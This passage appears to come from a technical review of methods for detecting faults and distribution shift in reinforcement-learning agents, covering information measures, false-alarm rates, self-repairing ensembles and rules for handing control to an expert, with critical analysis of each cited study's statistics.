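In an earlier study, *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) tracked the separate information terms as a simulated robotic arm learned to reach for a target. They sorted the arm's position relative to the target into 1,000 cells and its commands into 343, then counted how often each combination occurred.

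Over 200,000 training steps, the mutual information between observation and action rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits, and the time to reach the target fell from about 450 steps to about 4. The mutual information between the observation-action pair and the next observation rose from 3.15 to 3.46 bits, then fell to 1.93. Reid and colleagues interpret this fall as specialisation, in which the arm abandons exploratory movements and keeps a few efficient ones.

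The paper does not compute P, but its figures imply that P fell from 0.21 to 0.12 as the arm learned. A trained agent can therefore have a P far below a third, and P can fall as performance improves.

Reid and colleagues then froze the policy and added random noise to either the commands or the observations. The table gives the resulting changes in mutual information, in bits.

| Information between | Noise in commands | Noise in observations |
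|---|---|---|
| Observation and action | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| Action and next observation | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| Observation with action, and next observation | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| Observation and next observation | −0.80 | −1.83 |

They conclude that the pattern identifies the faulty part, since a sensor fault disturbs every link and an actuator fault does not affect the link between observation and action. But the sensor fault reduced that link by only 0.058 bits, about 2% of its value at the end of training. In the other rows, the two faults differ in the size of the change rather than its direction, and size also depends on how severe the fault is. Raising the variance of the command noise tenfold increased the loss in the last row from 0.80 to 1.32 bits. A severe actuator fault could probably be mistaken for a mild sensor fault.

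Reid and colleagues give detailed results for one of four training runs, which they describe as similar. Other agents vary much more between runs. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) trained agents on a simple game and repeated the same training 100 times. The mutual information between observation and action ranged from 0.000 to 0.918 bits, out of a possible 1. A monitor therefore needs a separate baseline for each trained agent, which the Information Digital Twin has.

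### Too many bins for the window

All these measures require probabilities. To estimate them, the monitor sorts continuous readings into bins and counts the combinations in a sliding window of recent steps. When there are many possible combinations and few steps, chance pairings are counted as regularities, and the estimated mutual information is too high. For example, if ten equally common observations were independent of the arm's 343 commands, the true mutual information would be zero, but the estimate from 5,000 steps would typically be about half a bit.

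Papadopoulos and Psannis use the standard Miller–Madow correction. It adds (m − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits to each estimated entropy, where m is the number of different values in the sample and N is the number of steps. The correction works well when N is much larger than m.

Reid and colleagues pooled all the steps of the arm's training up to each point, so their sample grew from 5,000 to 200,000 steps and the bias shrank. The link between observation and action therefore probably strengthened more than their figures suggest. Some of the later fall from 3.46 to 1.93 bits may only reflect the shrinking bias.

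The running agents are a harder case, with 17 observation variables and 6 action variables each. Hafez and colleagues sort each variable into three bins, combine the bins by body part into larger symbols, and estimate all the entropies from windows of 300 steps. If the symbols were so detailed that none occurred twice in a window, each of the three entropies would be log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. The numerator of P would have the same value, because each observation-action pair would occur once, with a single outcome. P would then be exactly 1/3, even for an agent that acted at random. Without an action variable, it would be 1/2.

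Those values are close to the 0.33 and 0.48 that Hafez and colleagues report for agents and the double pendulum, respectively. The agreement does not prove that their windows were too short, and they found that estimates were stable with three bins, though not with four. But they leave a systematic test of bin and window sizes to future work. Until someone runs that test, a P of 1/3 is weak evidence about agency.

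One check would be to shuffle the outcomes within each window, which destroys any real relation, and see how far P falls. But shuffling can mislead too. Papadopoulos and Psannis tested it on agents that had trained in separate runs and so could not have influenced each other. The agents all explored less as training went on, and two series that both change over time look related, so a shuffling test wrongly detected influence in 100% of the pairs in one game and 99.95% in another. The main tests used transfer entropy, a form of mutual information that measures influence in one direction, but ordinary mutual information failed in the same way. Shuffling only within short blocks of time reduced the error rate to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the intended 5%. In artificial series of random zeros and ones, however, the error rate rose to 31.75% when the proportion of ones changed quickly enough to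 vary within a block.

### Twenty-one running agents

The main test of the Information Digital Twin used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged body rewarded for running forward. Hafez and colleagues trained 21 agents with two standard algorithms, 11 with soft actor-critic (SAC) and 10 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and then froze their policies. They tested each agent on eight faults separately, for a total of 168 trials. The faults were random noise of 1%, 3% or 4% in the actions, noise of 1% or 3% in the observations, a push of 5 or 10 newtons, and a 10% increase in gravity.

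Each trial lasted 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. The first 14 episodes had no fault and provided a mean and standard deviation for each measure. The fault began in episode 15 and persisted until the end. Every 50 steps, the monitor computed its four measures over a window of the latest 300 steps and raised an alarm if any measure was more than three standard deviations from its mean. Hafez and colleagues applied the same rule to the average reward in each window.

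| Monitor | Faults detected | Median delay, in windows |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four measures | 89.3% | 42 |
| P alone | 73.2% | 74 |
| Forward uncertainty alone | 70.8% | 69 |
| Backward uncertainty alone | 69.6% | 75 |
| ΔH alone | 69.0% | 67 |
| Reward alone | 44.0% | 184 |

A delay of 42 windows is about two episodes, and 184 windows is about nine. The headline comparison of 89.3% with 44.0% is between four measures and one. P alone detected 73.2% of the faults, so nearly two-thirds of the advantage remains when each side uses one measure.

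The combined monitor mattered most for the PPO agents. In those agents, faults moved each information measure by about half a standard deviation on average, no more than they moved the reward. In the SAC agents, the information measures moved by about one standard deviation and the reward by 0.6. These shifts are small compared with the alarm threshold of three standard deviations. If a normally distributed measure shifts by half a standard deviation, it crosses the threshold in 0.6% of windows, compared with 0.27% before the fault. The monitor detects such a fault mainly because it checks hundreds of windows, which also gives it hundreds of opportunities to raise a false alarm on a healthy agent.

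### How often a healthy agent would raise an alarm

In 42 windows, the monitor compares four measures with their thresholds 168 times (by coincidence, also the number of trials). If the windows and measures were independent and normally distributed, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.9973¹⁶⁸,

or about 36%. On the same assumptions, half of all healthy agents would raise an alarm within 64 windows under a monitor with four measures, and within 256 under a monitor with one. That is a ratio of 4 to 1 with no fault present. The measured delays had a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

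Assuming that the windows and measures are independent overstates the rate of false alarms. Neighbouring windows share 250 of their 300 steps, and ΔH follows from the forward and backward uncertainties. About 710 windows remained after each fault began. If that many windows were independent, a single measure would raise a false alarm in 85% of healthy runs, but reward raised an alarm in only 44% of faulty runs.

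If we count only the windows that do not overlap, about 118 remain, and one measure would raise a false alarm in 27% of healthy runs. Four independent measures would do so in 72%. This 45-point difference equals the one between the monitor and reward in the HalfCheetah trials. Because the four measures are related, chance probably contributes less than that.

Chance less easily explains why each information measure did better than reward, since each had as many opportunities as reward to raise an alarm. But it could still be the explanation if the information measures are less stable than reward in healthy agents. Running the agents for 50 episodes without a fault and counting the alarms after episode 14 would test this directly. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specifically test for false alarms. They offer the 14 episodes before each fault as an implicit estimate of stability,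 but they used those episodes to set the thresholds, so the same episodes cannot test the thresholds independently.

It is also unclear which agents the results cover. In the theory paper, which reports the same experiment, Hafez and colleagues say they excluded five agents from the detection analysis because their rewards varied too much before the fault. That would leave 128 trials, but neither 89.3% nor 44.0% corresponds to a whole number of trials out of 128. They correspond to 150 and 74 out of 168. If the five agents were included, their variable rewards would have widened the reward thresholds and made reward monitoring look worse.

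Even a correct alarm may not be useful. A policy that loses no reward under 1% noise may need no correction, and a reward monitor that raised no alarm would be working correctly. The information measures are more valuable if the change they detect comes before a loss of reward. To show that, the study would need to report how often an alarm preceded a fall in reward and how often no fall followed.

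### Comparing the same moment in two runs

Scores can also rise when nothing is wrong. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, including HalfCheetah, and found that scores tended to drift upwards during an episode even without a fault. This happened because learned models often predict later events, such as contact with the ground, less accurately. A researcher who introduces a fault partway through an episode and compares later scores with earlier ones may mistake this drift for detection of the fault. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free episodes as faulty, eight of the fifteen detectors separated it from the earlier part.

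Their remedy is *matched-time evaluation*. Each faulty run is paired with a fault-free run that has the same random seed, and the researcher compares the two at the same step. If the score at step 300 is high in both runs, the researcher does not attribute the high score to the fault.

The correction can be large. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. It evaluated them by AUROC, the probability that a random score from the faulty period is higher than a random score from the fault-free one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, scored 0.901 in the ordinary comparison and 0.539 in the matched one. The ordinary comparison gave it 0.812 even on runs with no fault.

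The HalfCheetah study is less exposed to this problem than most. Its baseline covers 14 whole episodes, so drift within an episode widens the thresholds instead of crossing them. A robot that works a long shift without restarting would lack this protection, because its motors warm up and its battery drains after the baseline ends. Fault-free twins would still be worth adding to the HalfCheetah study to measure the missing false alarm rate.

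How soon a detector raises an alarm depends heavily on its threshold. In the lunar lander tests, the detector with the best matched AUROC, 0.874, took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score it had produced on fault-free validation data. In the later study, Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds so that about 5% of fault-free steps would exceed them, and the fastest detectors raised an alarm in 11 to 13 steps. But at that rate, a 1,000-step episode would have about 50 false alarms, too many for a system that calls a person each time.

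The later study also bears on whether a monitor needs backward uncertainty. Its main detector compared how well one model predicted the next state with how well another reconstructed the previous one. A version with only the forward model had nearly the same AUROC and responded about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it. They did not test the Information Digital Twin, and their detectors work on individual steps instead of whole windows. Still, a forward model has the advantage that it could detect reversed steering.

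### A corrective layer without a control law

The Information Digital Twin currently only monitors the agent, unlike controllers that already act on their own estimates. Hafez and colleagues describe a further layer that would close the loop by filtering the agent's observations when forward uncertainty accounts for most of the change, and damping its actions when backward uncertainty does. The policy would stay the same. They define the layer's interface but not its control law, and they did not test the layer. An engineer would still have to decide how strongly to filter or damp, and when to stop.

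The measures are of little use for that decision. In the coin example, a noisy outcome raises both uncertainties by the same amount, so the rule cannot determine which of the two responses to use. Either response could also do harm, because filtering usually delays observations and a robot that is losing its balance may need a stronger action.

If P returned to its usual value, that would not show that the correction had worked, because damping changes the entropy of the actions and so changes P directly. A controller designed only to raise P could do so by freezing the agent, which in the coin example gives P its maximum value of 0.5.

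## Controllers that correct themselves without human help

A controller that must keep moving has to find a better action as well as raise an alarm. The corrective layer of the Information Digital Twin is untested, but two systems from 2026 have corrected their own actions in simulation. One retrains a group of controllers on their combined output. The other adds corrections learned from earlier experience of the same kind of change.

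### Training on the consensus

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble of neural networks that controls simulated walking robots. Each network, or *member*, receives only some of the robot's sensor readings, because a random mask hides the rest. If a sensor breaks, the members that never used it should be unaffected.

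At every step, each member proposes an action as a normal distribution. The mean μ is the proposed action, and the variance σ² expresses how unsure the member is. The controller starts with the first member's proposal and merges in the others one at a time. For each new member n it computes a weight, the *Kalman gain*,

k = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σₙ²),

where μ̄ and σ̄² are the mean and variance of the merged proposal so far. It then updates them:

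new mean = (1 − k)μ̄ + kμₙ

new variance = (1 − k)σ̄² + kσₙ².

With two members, this weights each mean by the inverse of its variance. If the proposals are 0 and 10, with variances of 1 and 9, then k is 0.1 and the fused action is 1.0. Swapping the variances raises k to 0.9 and the fused action to 9.0.

With more than two members, the rule no longer matches inverse-variance weighting. A standard Kalman update has no kσₙ² term, so the merged variance shrinks with each member and later members get smaller weights. Under this rule, k stays at one half if all the members are equally sure, so five members get weights of 1/16, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Inverse-variance weighting would give each 1/5. Lemmel and colleagues note that the order matters, and they kept it fixed. A fault in the last member could do far more harm than one in the first.

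They took the rule from Valencia, Williams and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *CTD4* to combine several estimates of future reward during training. The fused variance also doesn't depend on how much the members disagree. In the two-member example it is 1.8, and it would still be 1.8 if both members had proposed 5. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the usual formula for an ensemble, which adds the variance of the members' means to their average variance and would give 30 for proposals of 0 and 10. An engineer who wants to trigger a call to a person should probably use the variance from this formula.

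The controller then treats the fused mean as the correct answer and trains every member towards it. The training loss is

−Σ (1 − kₙ²) log p(μ̄ | μₙ, σₙ²),

where μ̄ is now the final fused mean and kₙ compares the final fused variance with member n's own. The factor in brackets is largest for the least confident members. In the example, it is 0.97 for the member with a variance of 9 and 0.59 for the member with a variance of 1.

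The logarithm offsets some of this difference because its pull on a member's mean equals the distance to the label divided by the member's variance. The unsure member is 9 away with a variance of 9, and the confident one is 1 away with a variance of 1, so their pulls are equal before the factor applies. After it applies, the pull on the unsure member is only 1.7 times as strong as the pull on the confident one. If the variances stayed fixed and both proposals moved in proportion to these pulls, they would meet at about 3.8, well away from the original label of 1.0.

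Training a network with memory normally means storing a sequence of steps and working backwards through it, which is too slow for a robot in motion. Lemmel and colleagues instead use an approximation that keeps a running record of how each connection has influenced the network's memory, which lets them update the members after every step. When an expert is present, the expert's action can replace the fused mean as the label.

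### When the consensus is wrong

Suppose the right action is 0 and a broken sensor makes one member output 10. If that member's reported variance is the larger one, the label is 1.0, which is a small error. If it is the smaller one, the label is 9.0, and training changes the correct member the most.

The method therefore depends on members outputting high variance when a fault affects them. Lemmel and colleagues expect this, but *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) warns that modern networks of this type often remain overconfident under distribution shift. A direct check would compare the variances of affected and unaffected members just after a fault.

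A shared error is worse. If both members wrongly propose 10, the label is 10 whatever their variances, so training doesn't move either mean. It does reduce the variances, because a label at the centre of a normal distribution becomes more probable as the distribution narrows. Each update therefore makes both members more confident in the wrong action.

Something similar happens in language models, where the idea of training on a consensus originated. A model answers the same question many times and learns to favour the majority answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method with a small model on 30 competition mathematics problems, where the majority answer was nearly always wrong. Agreement among the answers rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Taking more samples makes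 the vote more stable but can't correct a wrong majority. If a model picks the right one of two possible answers 40% of the time, a vote among 101 samples is right only about 2% of the time. The paper concludes that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

Masking is meant to prevent shared errors. If each member of a five-member ensemble receives a random half of the readings, the chance that all five use a given sensor is 3%. The chance rises to 17% if each receives 70% of the readings, and without masking all five always use the sensor. The protection weakens when several sensors fail together. With four faulty sensors and half the readings masked, only about one member in sixteen would receive none of the faulty readings. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested mixtures of faults across several sensors.

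### Recovery from three sensor faults

Lemmel and colleagues trained their ensembles on 50 recorded runs by an expert program. They then introduced three faults, two with a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) and one with the two-legged HalfCheetah.

| Fault | Robot | Learning switched off | Learning switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint reading shifted by 0.1 | Ant | Unable to walk, with or without masking | Close to original performance with 50% or 70% of readings visible; no recovery with 100% |
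| One joint reading stuck at zero | Ant | Large loss of reward | Partial recovery with 50% visible |
| Noise growing steadily in two readings | HalfCheetah, never reset | Shorter distance before collapse | Significantly longer distance with 50% visible |

They show the recoveries as graphs and give no percentages. For the shifted reading, they used three random seeds and trained each ensemble for 100 episodes after the fault, which would be a long time for a real robot to spend relearning to walk.

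Masking during training was necessary for recovery from the shifted reading but not sufficient. Masked ensembles that did not learn after the shift walked no better than unmasked ones. This is hard to reconcile with the method's explanation that confident, unaffected members dominate the fused action, because a masked ensemble should then have kept walking without any learning. Either the affected members still had a lot of influence, or the unaffected ones could not walk with half the readings missing. Learning may have helped because the early labels, though too poor for walking, were better than most members' own proposals, so each update improved the next label.

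These experiments cannot separate the effect of a trigger from the effect of a correction, because the method has no trigger and learns at every step, whether or not a sensor has failed. Switching learning off isolates the effect of the correction, and full visibility isolates the effect of masking. Neither comparison tests the confidence weighting during recovery. That test would require an ensemble that learned from a plain average of the proposals. A long run with healthy sensors would show whether constant self-training gradually damages a controller that needs no repair.

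### Recognising a shift without knowing the remedy

Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, took a controller that steers a simulated two-legged walker from camera images and made the walker's torso three or five times as heavy. A separate network, frozen after training, turns a short run of images into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Embeddings from familiar conditions cluster together, so an embedding's distance from the centre of that cluster measures how unfamiliar the conditions are.

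The measure detects shifts well. Zhao's detector caught more than 95% of cases under every changed mass, including masses that Zhao had not used to calibrate it, with a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of familiar cases. The AUROC was at least 0.99.

A correction must specify which joints to move differently, in which direction and by how much, but the distance from the familiar centre is only a single number. The walker's embeddings were an average of 10.0 from the centre when friction was reduced and 9.8 when joint damping was doubled, so this distance doesn't distinguish a slippery floor from stiff joints. Zhao tried penalising unfamiliar plans, but the planner had no better plan to switch to.

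A more detailed detector can narrow down the problem. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measure unfamiliarity separately for a robot's camera images, instructions and joint positions. These measurements can show an engineer that the camera view is unfamiliar, but not how the arm should move.

Zhao's solution is to learn the corrections separately and use the embedding only to choose between them:

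1. Record the walker under each known shift, and average the embeddings to get a centre for that shift.
2. Find pairs of actions from better and worse stretches of those recordings.
3. Train a small network, called a *local expert*, to move the original controller's action towards the better action and away from the worse one.
4. In use, find the centre nearest to the current embedding. If it is a shift, add that expert's correction to the original action. If it is the familiar centre, add nothing.

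Because the original controller never changes, training on heavy torsos cannot overwrite its training on normal ones. The embedding triggers the correction in the fourth step, but the correction itself comes from experience of the shift, including evidence of which actions worked. A controller has no expert for a new kind of shift.

The experts brought consistent but very small gains. Zhao compared the two controllers over 30 paired episodes, then repeated the comparison with new random seeds to test whether the experts were reusable.

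| Condition | Original score | Change in first test | Change in second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso 3 times as heavy | 26.4 | +5.3 | +6.9 |
| Torso 5 times as heavy | 26.8 | +6.0 | +8.1 |

The original scores come from the first test. All four gains are statistically significant, but the changes under familiar conditions (+4.7 and −3.6) are not. However, the same controller scored 935 with reduced friction and 976 with doubled damping. If its score under familiar conditions is similar, the experts recovered less than 1% of the score lost to the heavier torso, and the walker still failed almost completely.

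The choice of training pairs also mattered, since an earlier version with the same design but less sharply separated pairs produced no significant gain. When the walker's motors were weakened, an expert reduced the score by 17 points, even though it predicted the preferred action in 78% of pairs, compared with 66% for the heavy-torso experts. With weak motors, the original controller's results varied so much that the preferred action in a pair had often done better only by chance.

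Choosing the right expert is harder than detecting a shift. Embeddings for different masses overlap so much that eight standard methods could barely distinguish shifts they had seen from new ones, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67. Zhao therefore defined the groups of shifts by hand.

Some of Zhao's comparisons vary the trigger separately from the correction. Under familiar conditions, applying a single correction everywhere lowered performance by 410 points, and using a coarse trigger lowered it by 40. Retraining the original controller lowered performance by 20 points in the first test and 50 in the second. Applying experts at random times was surprisingly competitive under shift. Zhao objects that random timing follows no principled rule, but the result suggests that the trigger contributes little to the gains and mainly protects performance under familiar conditions.

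Tests on changes that the experts had not trained for support the same conclusion. Without the option of adding nothing, the experts were always active and lowered performance by 23 points with reduced friction and 18 with doubled damping. With that option, they were active about 1% of the time or less, and the losses fell to 8 and 3 points. The later test may also have used a different version of the controller, so the trigger may not explain the whole improvement.

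### Testing the trigger separately

In a cleaner test, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (*LIBERO-MAX*, 2026) added noise and black patches to a simulated robot arm's camera images partway through 300 tasks. They compared no correction, image repair at every decision, and image repair only when the image quality was poor.

Without repair, the robot completed 40.7% of the tasks. Constant repair raised this by 6.7 percentage points and triggered repair by 7.0. The difference of 0.3 points has a 95% interval from −3.3 to 4.0, so the experiment does not show that triggered repair improves success more than constant repair. The trigger activated at only 1.4% of decisions in the runs without added noise, so it did avoid unnecessary repairs. When the correction is as harmless as cleaning an image, a trigger may save little more than computation.

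A trigger matters more when the correction takes control of the robot's arm. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) samples two proposals from a robot's policy for the same observation, each starting from different random noise. If they differ strongly at two decisions in a row, the system finds a similar moment in a successful demonstration and moves the arm once towards the robot's position at that moment. It then returns control to the policy.

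With three different policies, success rose from 49.3% to 58.0%, from 70.0% to 73.7% and from 80.2% to 84.6%. The third policy gained most when the arm started in an unusual position, where success rose from 61.0% to 82.4%. These figures compare the whole system with the policy alone, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the trigger and how much from the retrieved movement. Like the ensemble's consensus, the trigger misses consistent errors, so it will not fire when a policy proposes the same wrong action twice.

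False alarms can cancel the benefit of a time-consuming response. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the state of simulated robot arms at many points during each task, then resumed from those points with different responses. One response was to stop and start again. Stopping a failing attempt early saves some time, but stopping one that would have succeeded adds a reset and another full attempt. Even a detector that caught every failure would do more harm than good if it also interrupted more than about 2.0% to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded, depending on the policy and task.

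The available responses also determine how many failures an alarm can prevent. In one set of 66 failed attempts, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked for any saved point from which the robot still had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. They found such a point in 14 of the attempts when the robot could only continue, and in 34 when it could also follow a short script that released the object, backed away and tried again. In the other 32, neither response reached that rate from any saved point, so even a perfectly timed alarm would have had to trigger a different response.

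## Handing control to an expert in unfamiliar environments

If an expert can take over, the agent only has to recognise that it needs help, and the expert supplies the correction. This avoids the problem Zhao faced of detecting a shift without knowing how to respond to it. But each handover takes up the expert's time, and a handover after the mistake may be useless.

### Cautious plans and calls for help in driving

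Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used disagreement among models first to choose a safer route and then to call an expert. They trained several neural networks on recorded drives by a simulator's autopilot. Each network k gives a likelihood, q_k(y | x), that an expert in scene x would follow route y. Their planner, *robust imitative planning* (RIP), picks the route whose lowest score is highest:

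y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x).

A further term, omitted here, favours routes that end near the destination. Another version of RIP averages the scores instead of taking the lowest.

Suppose that three networks score three routes through a roundabout, and that none of them met a roundabout in training.

| Route | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
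| Cut across to the left | −1 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 18 |
| Cut across to the right | −10 | −1 | −10 | −10 | 18 |
| Follow the curve | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 | 0.2 |

A planner with only the first network would cut across to the left, but RIP follows the curve. If a lorry blocked the curve, both remaining routes would have a variance of 18, and the adaptive version, AdaRIP, would call the expert, as it does whenever the variance of its chosen route exceeds a threshold. It then follows the expert's route and uses it to update its networks. Like other triggers based on disagreement, this one does not fire when the networks agree, even if all three score a route at −10.

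Filos and colleagues tested RIP on simulated scenes absent from training and compared it with the deep imitative model, an earlier planner that uses a single network. The table gives the percentage of successful trips. The optimistic version of RIP uses each route's highest score.

| Scene | Single network | RIP, lowest score | RIP, average score | RIP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74.3 | 87.1 | 84.3 | 68.6 |
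| Busy town | 47.1 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 50.9 |
| Hills | 70.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| Roundabouts | 20.0 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 6.0 |

The optimistic version also has several networks but does little better than the single network on two scenes and worse on the other two. RIP's gains therefore come from how it combines the scores. On unusual turns, RIP's gain is no larger than the standard error.

RIP still failed on most roundabout trips, where an expert could help. On the hardest scenes, AdaRIP's success rate rose as the autopilot supplied more demonstrations. Filos and colleagues show this only as curves. They report no comparison with asking the expert at random moments, so the result does not show that disagreement is a good signal for when to ask. They also warn that the updates need many demonstrations and can overwrite what the networks learned before.

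### GalilAI: experiments before a handover

An agent can miss a change if its usual actions never reveal it. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota et al., 2021) gives the example of an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in crosswinds. If an engine fails, the agent may attribute the odd readings to a strong crosswind and increase the fuel flow, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might swing the aircraft from side to side and conclude from its poor response that an engine was damaged.

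GalilAI looks for such an experiment in three steps:

1. It collects the training environments that most resemble the new one. A robot that can't lift a cube would collect the environments with heavy cubes.
2. It searches for a sequence of actions that splits the observations from all these environments into two tight, well-separated groups.
3. If the new environment is alone in its group, GalilAI concludes that something has changed that never varied in training, such as the condition of a motor. Otherwise, it concludes that the cube is merely heavy.

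Sontakke and colleagues tested GalilAI on a simulated three-fingered robot and on simulated walking and hopping bodies. With the three-fingered robot, GalilAI raised no false alarms and detected every change in how often the robot received sensor readings. It was much worse at detecting small changes. It often missed a 20% change in mass for two of the bodies, and it had limited success when gravity was close to normal. Some of GalilAI's experiments are easy to interpret. It did headstands to test a body's mass without involving friction, and it let a body fall freely to measure gravity regardless of mass.

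Sontakke and colleagues suggest that the agent could then hand control to a human, but they did not test this. Finding a good experiment would probably also take many attempts in the new environment, and an aircraft about to land doesn't have time for them.

### YRC-Bench: choosing who acts at every step

AdaRIP's threshold depended on crash data, including data from the novel scenes. Developers often have no such data before deployment. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how to choose a handover rule without access to either the new environment or the expert. They call this problem *Learning to Yield and Request Control* (YRC), and their benchmark for it is YRC-Bench.

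Two agents share one body, such as a game character or a robot arm. The novice has mastered the training tasks, and the expert is good at the test tasks. At every step, a rule selects which of the two acts, based on the situation and the novice's internal calculations but without access to the expert's. The rule also has to cover when to return control to the novice, which most earlier work on asking for help doesn't address.

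The reward at step t is

r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α x_t R̄.

Here R(s_t, a_t) is the task's own reward, and x_t is 1 if the expert acts and 0 if the novice does. Danesh and colleagues leave x_t implicit. R̄ is the expert's average reward per step when it does the test tasks alone, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for using the expert.

If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1. At an α of 0.5, leaving every step to the expert nets 5 points, while earning the same 10 points with only 20 expert steps nets 9. At an α of 1, leaving every step to the expert nets about zero. Users value an expert's time differently, so the benchmark tests each rule at six values of α and scores it by the area under the resulting curve.

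#### Rehearsing with a weaker novice

Most rules for handing control to an expert have a setting, such as a confidence threshold, that someone must choose before deployment. Danesh and colleagues choose it in a trial run with stand-ins for the real participants.

| Role in deployment | Stand-in during the rehearsal |
|---|---|
| Expert | The fully trained novice |
| Novice | A weakened novice, with half the training or 10 demonstrations instead of 100 |
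| Test tasks | The training tasks |

Developers run every candidate rule in the rehearsal and deploy the one with the best score. The weakened novice's score on the training tasks must be at most half the full novice's score on those tasks, and at most five times the full novice's score on the test tasks. To check the second condition, developers need one fact about deployment, which is how well the full novice will do there.

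Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they could not meet these conditions. They observed that the rehearsal predicted poorly in many of those environments, so their results make it look somewhat better than it is. The rehearsal may also misrepresent uncertainty, because an undertrained agent is probably uncertain when it makes mistakes, while a well-trained agent in the wrong environment may be confident.

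#### Rules and results

The simplest rules are to always use the expert, never use it, or choose between the expert and the novice with a fair coin at every step. A tuned random rule calls the expert with a fixed probability chosen in the rehearsal. Five others call the expert when the novice's confidence is low, using measures such as the entropy of its action probabilities or the gap between its two most probable actions. Another uses Deep SVDD, which, like Zhao's detector, measures how far an input is from the centre of familiar inputs.

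As an upper benchmark, Danesh and colleagues trained a network with reinforcement learning to choose between the novice and the expert. This *oracle* was trained on the test tasks with the real expert, so developers could not use it in the situation the benchmark represents.

The comparison covered 23 methods in 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks. No method came first in more than 3 environments, partly because many of the methods are close variants that split the wins. Methods tuned in the rehearsal came first in 14 of the 19 environments. The tuned random rule beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and the confidence rules significantly outperformed the detector in 10.

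Ordinary rules performed nearly as well as the oracle in three environments: a maze with lethal lava, where the novice's confidence clearly separates safe steps from dangerous ones; a maze where the agent must find a key and unlock a door; and a climbing game. On the robot-arm tasks, even the weakest version of the oracle performed much better than the best ordinary rule.

| Robot-arm task | Lead of the weakest oracle over the best ordinary rule |
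|---|---|
| Packing pairs of objects into boxes | 13.7% |
| Separating piles | 20.9% |
| Assembling kits | 30.7% |
| Putting a block in a bowl | 35.1% |
| Stacking a pyramid of blocks | 40.3% |

To find the cause of these gaps, Danesh and colleagues first let the ordinary methods choose their settings on the real test tasks. This made little difference except in two of the video games. They then replaced the ordinary rules with the oracle's networks, but still chose among the networks in the rehearsal. Performance rose substantially in 10 environments. They conclude that thresholds are too simple and that researchers should search a wider range of rules.

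But the oracle's networks were also trained on the test tasks, so some of the improvement may come from having seen those tasks rather than from the networks' flexibility. Training the same kind of network entirely within the rehearsal would separate the two explanations. YRC-Bench supports such training, but Danesh and colleagues leave it to future work.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a related problem in which the learner stops instead of handing control to an expert. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from the training environment and recordings of the states an expert passes through in the test environment, without the expert's actions. Its policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and it should match the expert whenever it acts in the test environment. The first requirement rules out a policy that always stops, which would meet the second but be useless.

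### Why random calls can beat uncertainty

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that suggests why the random rule did so well. It used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. This is called *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent had learned a goal that matched the real one only in training.

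Trinh and colleagues tested rules that let the agent call an expert when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. Every rule improved on no help. But the agent seldom called when it reached the coin, and mostly called at the far right wall, after passing the coin.

The agent seems to have been about as confident overall in the new levels as in the training levels. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the values recorded in training. A threshold that would have triggered calls on 20% of training steps also triggered them on about 20% of test steps, and the same was true of other percentiles.

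At the same help rate, calling the expert at random did significantly better than calling based on action probabilities, and about as well as the best detector, which flagged unusual patterns in the agent's internal representation of the game. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random calls succeed because they are spread over the whole level, so some come before the mistake.

Trinh and colleagues also trained two rules directly on the test levels to see how well such a rule could perform, and both beat every other method by a wide margin. The first rule, which used the game's images, called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The second, which used the agent's internal representation, called on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. This second rule had learned to call near ledges, where the coin often was. They infer that the agent's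 internal representation does not include the coin. If so, no threshold on the agent's uncertainty could make it ask for help at the right moment.

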